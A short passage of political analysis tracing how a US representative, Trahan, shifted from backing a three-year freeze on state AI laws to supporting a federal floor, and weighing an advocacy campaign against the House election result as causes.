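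Trahan's change of position on pre-emption is the hardest to attribute to one cause. In early June Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, but she proposed the three-year freeze that week. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state legislators opposed the freeze, and in July she narrowed it. She did not move to a federal floor, which states could exceed, until November, 16 days after her party won the House. The campaign may have persuaded her slowly, but the election also meant she no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. She will still need some in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats and most bills need 60 votes. A bill would then go to Trump, who in September called fears about AI a "hoax".
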